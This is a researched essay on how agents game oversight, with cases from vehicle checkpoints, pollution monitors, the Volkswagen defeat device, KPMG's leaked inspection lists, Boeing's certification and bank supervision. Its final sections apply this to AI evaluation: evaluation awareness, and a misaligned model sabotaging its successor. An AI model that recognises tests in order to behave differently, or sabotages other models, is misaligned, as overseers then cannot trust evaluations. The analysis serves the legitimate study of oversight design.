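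If this explanation is right, an overseer considering more frequent checks should first ask what the agent learns from each one. Repeating a check mainly makes the agent more afraid of it if the check works, but gives the agent practice in finding the gap if there is one.

### Spreading checks out or concentrating them

The Rajasthan experiment mainly tested where to put the checkpoints. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that the larger round, in 2011, covered 183 police stations, 123 of which ran checkpoints. Local police chiefs named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always used the best one, and others rotated among the three in an order the researchers drew at random.

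Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 29% and night-time deaths by 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which are rarer. (The paper's abstract lists reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but in the tables those figures are for both kinds of checkpoint combined.) Daytime accidents rose where checkpoints rotated, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier.

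Among stations with one checkpoint a week, police caught significantly more drunk drivers at fixed sites than at rotating ones during the first two weeks, as expected, because the fixed sites were the best places to look. Drivers then learned where the fixed checkpoints were, and the number caught there per night fell as past checks accumulated, while at rotating sites it did not. A police chief who judged the two strategies by early arrests could easily have picked fixed checkpoints, the strategy that failed. The chief could also have mistaken the later fall in arrests for success, although accidents had not fallen significantly.

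But the drivers did not simply move to the next road. At the end of the campaign, the police planned one checkpoint at every station's second-best site, and 109 stations (about 60%) carried it out. Where earlier checkpoints had stayed at the best site, the police caught far fewer drunk drivers on this second road than at stations that had run no campaign, even though it had never had a checkpoint and drivers could have used it to avoid the first road. Duflo and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw a checkpoint on the main road assumed the second was also risky. They estimate from a statistical model of the drivers' choices that some moved to the less popular third road.

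Spreading checks out is not always best, even in theory. The fish vendor who has learned to hide hake stops selling it only when the chance of an inspection exceeds 16.7%. An overseer who can manage a combined probability of 40% across two markets can split it evenly and deter the vendor in both, with 20% in each. But if the combined probability is only 20%, an even split gives 10% in each and deters the vendor in neither. The overseer would then do better to put all 20% into one market and deter the vendor there.

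Agents' expectations also matter. Checkpoints were extremely rare in Rajasthan before the experiment, and they stayed rare outside the programme while it ran. Surveyors saw only seven in 925 nights at comparison-group stations. Duflo and colleagues used their model to simulate other campaigns. For drivers with so little experience of checkpoints, the best campaign lasted longer than the 82 days the police had managed and put only 35% of checkpoints on the favourite road, because it takes time to convince people that the police are checking everywhere. For drivers who knew what to expect from many past campaigns, the best one lasted 21 days and put 75% of checkpoints on the favourite road, as a show of force. Announcing its start to these drivers ended drunk driving completely in the simulation. The results suggest that an announcement can deter by itself if the overseer has a record of following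 through, but they depend on how well the model describes real drivers, and no police force has tested the second campaign.

### Good behaviour on the day

Agents who can foresee a check may also behave better while it lasts. That does real good, but it can mislead the overseer about how they behave the rest of the time.

In Puerto Rico the comptroller's office audits municipal governments on a schedule they know in advance. Some audit reports come out shortly before an election, when voters can use them, and others come out too late. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found that corruption was considerably lower in municipalities whose reports were due before the vote, and that their mayors won re-election more often. But the next audit of the same municipalities found no less corruption than elsewhere. Voters had apparently mistaken mayors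 who were responding to an approaching audit for honest ones, and rewarded them.

The audits still reduced corruption for a while. But an accurate report on one period can mislead voters about the next, because the agent has less reason to behave once the results are out. Bobonis and colleagues concluded that audits have to be timely and ongoing.

American air quality monitoring works on a much shorter cycle. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Many monitoring sites measure it only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes each year's sampling calendar in advance. State and local governments have reason to want low readings, because a county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal approval for highway projects.

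*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) checked these areas using daily passes of a NASA satellite. From 2001 to 2013, the air around sites on the one-in-six schedule contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Almost nothing else runs on a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the one-in-six schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

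The gap was concentrated in the periods that matter most for compliance. It was over 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when recent air had been good. If ground-level pollution varied as much as the satellite measure, the monitored days after a month above the limit would have understated the true average by more than 5%, which could decide a borderline case.

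Zou also found some evidence of how local officials may have produced the gap. Many cities issue warnings on days with bad air that ask people to drive less and save energy. Officials were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a day when the monitors were running, though that accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Industry probably played a part too, since the largest gaps were more common in counties with many wood-products plants, which usually run well below capacity and can easily shift production by a day.

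After a site closed, pollution rose on what would have been its monitored days and hardly changed on the rest, so the earlier drop on monitored days does not seem to have come from moving pollution to other days. The governments and factories had been suppressing some pollution one day in six, which benefited the people breathing the air. But it misled the overseer, because the EPA treated the cleaner day as typical of the other five.

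### When surprise is not enough

An overseer can keep an agent from foreseeing a check by arriving without warning, but the agent may still recognise the check once it starts. For example, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, sends inspectors to each one without notice every 18 to 36 months. The inspectors watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes, but staff know they are being inspected as soon as the team arrives.

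*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Across 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the reduction was 0.12 percentage points. That implies about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks (margin of error about 25 to 540). In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted reduction was 0.38 points. To test whether chance could explain the overall result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real dates produced a larger reduction than 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

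The effect faded soon after the inspectors left, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an account published by Harvard Medical School. The effect did not include lower rates of hospital-acquired infection, even though hand-washing is one of the things inspectors watch. The researchers suspect that being observed made clinicians more attentive in general, but they could not identify what the clinicians did differently.

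The visits were good for patients while they lasted, but they pose a mild problem for the overseer, because the inspectors saw hospitals when they were slightly safer than usual. The staff were probably not trying to deceive anyone, but doctors who concentrate harder in front of an inspector still distort the sample. More expertise would not have let the inspectors correct for this. They would have needed the death records from the weeks when they were away, which Barnett and colleagues used.

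### The cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen knew the US emissions test in advance, and software in its diesel cars could detect when the test was being run. To certify a new model in the United States, a technician runs it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Holding the procedure constant makes the results comparable between models, but it also means that a car being tested behaves in ways that cars on roads rarely do, such as turning its wheels while the steering wheel stays still.

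According to the notice of violation that the EPA issued in September 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the emissions test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road, it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from the model years 2009 to 2015. All of these models had passed the test, and the laboratory measurements were accurate, but regulators did not routinely measure the same cars' emissions on the road.

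Regulators had reason to want an on-road test for cars. In 1998 the EPA settled with makers of truck engines whose software relaxed emission controls on the highway. It later introduced on-road testing for trucks but continued to rely mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found the discrepancy while trying to show European regulators that diesels sold under the stricter American rules were clean in normal driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly between Los Angeles and Seattle. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide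 limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens met the standard on rollers in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

That contrast was the strongest evidence of cheating, because a faulty car would probably have failed in both places. But it wasn't proof, because road tests vary with hills, weather and driving style. Volkswagen offered technical explanations of this kind when the regulators asked, and in December 2014 it proposed a recall to update the software. In May 2015 California's engineers began testing repaired cars on the road and in the laboratory. They also altered the laboratory test by repeating one part of the standard sequence, and nitrogen oxide emissions climbed as the test went on.

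The regulators then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted to using the software, nearly 16 months after the university published its findings and about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale. The measurement was fairly quick. Most of the delay came because Volkswagen kept offering new innocent explanations that had to be ruled out, and it ended when the regulators withheld the certification the company needed.

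Volkswagen's advantage over the regulators was mainly that its engineers knew what the software did. The regulators could have understood the trick if they had known about it. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, later located the test-detecting logic by analysing the cars' software from the outside. An AI model's ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, may not depend on a few explicit conditions that an investigator could find this way.

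### What hidden and continuous measurement costs

An overseer can measure in a way the agent doesn't notice, as the mystery shoppers did. This deals with both foresight and recognition, provided the overseer can identify a violation on sight, as the shoppers could identify hake. The shoppers could establish whether a stall sold hake, but not how much, since a customer who asked would have aroused suspicion. They also could not safely observe bribes or threats. The researchers promised not to pass on vendors' names, so no one was fined because of a mystery shopper. If Sernapesca had started issuing fines on the shoppers' evidence, vendors would have had a reason to distrust unfamiliar customers and might have begun to spot the shoppers. An overseer can avoid some of this risk by using hidden checks only to estimate how much its ordinary inspections miss. A similar measurement aimed at the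 auditor is called a backcheck.

Randomising the schedule is cheaper and was worth the money in Chile. Inspectors had to be on call for longer, which raised the programme's cost by a tenth, from about $62,900 to $69,200. But random visits worked so much better than predictable ones that each fish saved cost about a third as much. The table gives Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's estimates, including those for a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers not to buy hake in September.

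| Measure | Reduction in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| One inspection a week | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| Two inspections a week | 7.0 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | 13 | $4.98 |

The costs per fish are less certain than they look, because they are calculated from reductions that have wide margins of error. The difference between one and two inspections a week is especially doubtful. The consumer campaign cost little more per fish than unpredictable inspections, and vendors in areas that had only the campaign did not hide or freeze fish, since hiding it would not have helped them sell to customers who no longer wanted it. The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign the following year, partly because it expected vendors to keep finding new ways around inspections.

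Randomisation would be harder for air quality. The particulate monitors in Zou's study mostly used filters that staff had to collect and send to a laboratory, which is difficult at short notice. The EPA could draw random dates a year ahead, but local governments would need to know the dates, and Zou's evidence suggests that some of them contributed to the problem.

Measuring every day instead would leave no unwatched day to exploit, but it costs more. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling one day in six. Sampling one day in three may recover much of the benefit, since Zou found an average gap of less than 0.3% around such sites, too small to distinguish from zero. Even among these, sites far from any daily monitor showed signs of gaming.

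Car regulators have used both road tests and surprise. A week after the Volkswagen notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests resembling normal driving, but did not say what they would be. The European Union made road tests compulsory for new car models from September 2017. These tests were harder to recognise than laboratory tests, but the standard was much looser. Because road conditions vary, the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

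Continuous measurement also fails if the agent controls the instrument. A pollution monitor in Jersey City was suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that it collected 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters showing a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The alerts come from local governments' own forecasts, so the officials responsible for the monitors could know in advance which days were likely to have high pollution, although the timing alone cannot prove that anybody switched the monitors off on purpose.

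## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

An overseer who cannot take every measurement can make the agent hire an auditor. The overseer then has a second agent to check, because the auditor also knows things the overseer does not, such as whether anyone took the measurements. In most audit markets, the audited firm picks the auditor, pays the fee and can replace the auditor if it dislikes the report.

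### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when its High Court ordered them because government inspections were failing. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor can lose its certificate for filing false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

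Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the board, as reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

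Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges backchecked the auditors, making unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of their readings, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which plants the colleges would visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

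Late in the second year, the colleges also made visits to some of the plants under the old system, which their auditors did not expect. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%.

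| Per 100 readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| False passes | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Implied detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The detection rates in the last row are calculated from the other figures, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming. Those under the old system may have run their filters that day, which could explain some of the gap without false reporting, but the gap nearly closed under the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit and the colleges found 14% there.

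Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm with itself to check whether the new system's better pay had simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so the improvement did not come from a change in who audited. The comparison also shows that these firms had been able to measure pollution all along. Any of the board's staff could have understood the information it was missing, but the auditors had been paid, in effect, not to supply it.

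The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The parts seem to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Backchecks would have less effect on an auditor the plant hires, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to do the sampling.

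Two clues suggest what the separate effects were, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began. During the last round of visits, audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked started reporting more accurately at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

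### What the plants did

Six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The fall came from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

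The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant exceeding the limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. In terms of the inspection game, the reform raised the detection rate for all plants, but the penalty was large only for the worst polluters. A plant slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit, and the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones.

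Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### When the auditor gets the inspector's list

The United States has had a permanent system for checking auditors since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB inspects some of these audits by reviewing the auditors' working papers. It keeps its selection secret until it notifies the audit firm. The system therefore relies on auditors to provide the papers and on PCAOB staff to keep the selection secret.

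The 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021), an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to which a former KPMG partner consented, describes the firm's response. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it, and he brought the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". There is no sign that anyone at KPMG altered papers that year, as the firm had already locked nearly all the files.

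The next leak came at a better time for KPMG, which could still revise its audit files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, phoned a former colleague now at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients due for inspection. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, he was leaking information while looking for a job at the firm. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but professional standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Its national office used the time to review the papers for seven banks and propose revisions. One partner told colleagues that this was routine work on all 35 banks in an internal quality programme.

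KPMG had often been criticized for how it audited banks' reserves against bad loans. In 2016 the inspectors had no comments on the general part of these reserves, and they singled out two of the bank audits as so good that the PCAOB wanted to find out why. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan reserves at six. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it suggests that the first results were a poor guide to KPMG's usual work.

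The PCAOB's inspectors knew how to judge the audit of a loan reserve, but KPMG only needed to know in advance where they would look. The inspectors could not detect the leak from the audit files, because a file improved before an inspection looks like one that was good from the start. The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner heard that her audit was on the new list and became suspicious, and the firm's management reported it.

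KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's announcement, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. In 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise those involved. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report, which would have prevented most of the revisions in 2016. The lock would not have prevented misuse of the 2017 list, which named audits still in progress. KPMG could have used that list to do better work on the selected audits, giving the PCAOB a false picture of the others.

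The SEC also found that KPMG staff had cheated on training exams, including ones that an earlier SEC order had required because of audit failures. Some staff lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and at times passed with less than 25% of the answers correct. KPMG ran these exams on its own server, so the SEC's remedy for the audit failures relied on the auditors to report their own scores.

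The engineering colleges in Gujarat were better protected than the PCAOB against this kind of leak. They audited a different class of factory, so they never competed for the plants they visited, and the auditors they checked were small private firms. KPMG, by contrast, was an attractive employer for a PCAOB inspector. This problem is hard to avoid when the work needs expertise, because audit firms want to hire the people who can tell a good bank audit from a bad one.

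### When the agent's employees do the checking

Aircraft manufacturers in the United States do part of the regulator's checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to confirm on its behalf that a design meets its requirements. Like bank examiners and some AI evaluators, they work inside the company they check, but Boeing employs them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

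The FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes to an aircraft were significant, and Boeing did not flag its MCAS software (Gates, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, 2021). Boeing modified the software during development but sent the FAA no certification documents about the changes, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

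In 2016 an authorised representative at Boeing raised concerns inside the company, including about repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of a congressional investigation. The same investigation found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the test result from the FAA, according to *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* in the magazine Plane & Pilot.

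Official bodies describe the failure differently. The House Transportation Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blames "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve Boeing's interests. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not make the authorised representatives independent enough. These findings are compatible, because a regulator can follow every rule and still miss the most dangerous part of an aircraft if the rules let the manufacturer decide what the regulator needs to look at.

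The FAA mostly lacked information, and its engineers would have understood the ten-second result at once. But Boeing also lacked some of the understanding that the FAA was missing. According to the House committee, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A complete file might therefore have helped the FAA less than it would have helped the directors of Wells Fargo.

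It is also unclear whether the FAA would have done better without delegation. The inspector general described its historical safety record as excellent, and there is no comparable set of aircraft that the FAA certified entirely with its own staff.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on new technology in existing aircraft models. A law passed in 2020 allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on authorised representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle allegations that included such pressure. These changes make it costlier to pressure the representatives, but Boeing still pays their salaries. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly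 influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even while the FAA was retesting the 737 MAX after the crashes.

### Does distance help?

A common proposal is to replace auditors regularly, before they grow too close to the people they check. Three former SEC chairmen recommended this to Congress when it was drafting the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, but the law did not include it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit under the system that produced the false passes. If the plant also chooses the next auditor, that auditor has the same incentive as the last one.

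China rotates its auditors differently, because the Communist Party's provincial leadership appoints them. *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) used the turnover of provincial chief auditors to compare what audits found in the same city under different chiefs, across 277 cities from 2006 to 2016. When the chief had been born in the city, audits found 38% less suspicious money, even though there were about as many audits.

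A smaller amount could also mean that officials behaved better because they didn't expect to fool a chief auditor who knew the city. Nobody backchecked these audits, so Chu and colleagues had to test this explanation indirectly. They found the shortfall even in a chief's first year, when audits mostly cover spending that officials planned before they knew who would check it. The shortfall was also smaller in years when the city's mayor or party secretary left office, which brings in a powerful party department to supervise the audit. Their estimates imply a shortfall of about 25% in those years, compared with 49% in ordinary years. This difference fits leniency better than deterrence, because closer supervision should make a lenient auditor stricter but shouldn't make officials more willing to try to fool a knowledgeable one.

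In a third test, state-owned companies showed more signs of manipulating their reported earnings under a hometown auditor, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If they had feared the auditor, they should have manipulated less. The measure is rough, and another common measure of manipulation showed only a weak relationship. Taken together, though, the tests suggest that hometown auditors were lenient. They don't show whether the auditors took bribes or just went easy on people from home.

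Auditors seem to need only a little distance. Chiefs born in a neighbouring city, or elsewhere in the province, found about as much as chiefs from further away. The hometown effect also did not clearly grow with a chief's years in the job. The study therefore supports keeping auditors away from places where they have ties, but gives little support to the idea that familiarity builds up over time and that regular rotation fixes it.

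The drawback of using distant auditors is that they know less. A local auditor may know which contractor is the mayor's cousin and which road was never built. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and conclude only that favouritism outweighed local knowledge in the cities they studied, so the balance could differ elsewhere. In Gujarat, an outsider with sampling equipment could find out what mattered in a day. An auditor new to a bank may need a year to understand its books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. Distance from Boeing would have made the authorised representatives more independent, but they were useful to the FAA because they knew the aircraft.

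In a later Chinese reform, piloted in 2016, six provinces took over the budgets and staffing decisions of city audit offices from the cities. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) found that detection of suspicious spending rose by more than 50% compared with provinces outside the pilot. It also rose in cities that kept the auditors they had appointed before the reform, who still had their local knowledge but whose budgets and careers the city no longer controlled.

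Independence may explain only part of the gains, because audit offices also received more money. The gains were largest where the province took over their financing, particularly in poorer cities. Some of these offices may have missed suspicious spending because they could not afford to look for it, just as an auditor in Gujarat could not do 40,000 rupees' worth of sampling for 24,000.

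## Does it help to place the overseer inside the organisation?

The Chinese audit reform kept auditors who knew the city but gave them an employer outside it. American bank supervisors have long tried something similar by stationing government examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners learn things that never reach a formal report, but they also rely on the bank's staff to explain its records and need their continued goodwill.

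Working inside an organisation mainly helps an overseer see what is happening there. The effect of this access depends on whether the overseer can also report findings to people who can use them and make the agent change course. Bank examiners can see inside banks and force changes, but the law forbids them to tell the public what they find. The evaluators who moved into AI companies in 2026 can see a good deal and publish much of it, but they cannot force any changes.

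### Examiners with a desk at the bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps resident examiners at the largest ones all year. They read the reports that go to management, interview staff, and test samples of loans and controls. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank in writing to fix it. They also rate the bank, which affects what it may do. If the bank does not respond, its supervisors can impose fines or issue binding orders. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and kept the limit in place for more than seven years.

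Resident examiners were at Wells Fargo throughout the years when employees opened unauthorised accounts. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), they learned in January 2010 of 700 complaints from employees about colleagues gaming the sales incentives. They asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive whose division the complaints concerned, why there were so many. She answered that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints and that the bank investigated them. The examiners needed no special skill to understand the figure, but they accepted her explanation, and the OCC found no evidence that they had looked for the root cause.

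After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision. In *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim wrote that some staff thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark and he refused, according to Jake Bernstein's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica.

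Beim was at least as worried about deference within the New York Fed. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus tended to weaken examiners' findings. An examiner who stood up to the bank could still see a finding weakened at the Fed, and moving that examiner out of the bank would not have prevented this. Beim relied on interviews with people looking back on a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from outside, so his report cannot show how much of the examiners' deference to the banks came from working inside them.

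### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

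Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had noticed many of its problems. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about how the bank would raise cash in a crisis, but they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. The bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021 but made no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but it failed before they had done so or finished an enforcement agreement they had begun preparing in 2022.

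Barr concluded that supervision failed partly because supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and partly because they did too little about the problems they did identify. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr attributed some of this pressure to policies introduced under his predecessor. That explanation favours Barr, who took office in July 2022, but the dates and the number of findings do not depend on his interpretation.

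The bank was not much better informed or more capable than its examiners. They could see its records, and the risk that rising rates pose to long-term bonds is standard textbook material. They had the power to stop the bank but used it too slowly. Depositors and investors might have put pressure on the bank themselves if the findings had not been confidential. Supervisors have a good reason to keep such findings secret, because publishing them in 2021 might have started the run earlier.

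### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Failed banks are a poor sample for judging supervision as a whole, and the Federal Reserve's twelve districts offer a better comparison. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank may be a top priority in one district and a low priority in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, confirmed from supervisors' time records that the top-ranked banks in a district get extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. They then matched these banks with similar ones in other districts. The closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and suffered less when the industry did badly, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

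Matched banks can still differ in ways that researchers do not observe. An office move in 1983 allows a better test. The regional supervisor of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went along. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche compared the associations it oversaw with institutions that had not lost their supervisors. The associations with less supervision took more risks, and costly failures followed. Their behaviour had not caused the move, so reduced supervision is a more convincing explanation here than in most studies. But the Texan economy did badly later in the decade, so the failures are harder to attribute to reduced supervision than the earlier risk-taking is.

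It also matters who supervises. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed. The paper found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks. Part of the difference arose because state examiners gave more weight to the local economy, perhaps because they did not want to put pressure on a bank that local businesses depended on.

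These studies are good evidence that more supervision reduces risk and that supervisors with local concerns may be more lenient. None of them compares examiners based at a bank with the same number of visiting examiners, so the effect of basing examiners inside the bank is still unknown.

### Evaluators with company equipment

Until recently, outside evaluators of AI models mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies scheming, argues that this is not enough, for three reasons. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its public release. A misaligned model might sabotage its successor, for instance. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every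 copy of the model, and an evaluator who receives only the model cannot check those. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo wrote this while preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about procedures is hard to dispute, because outsiders can't borrow a company's monitoring system to test it the way regulators could borrow a Volkswagen and drive it.

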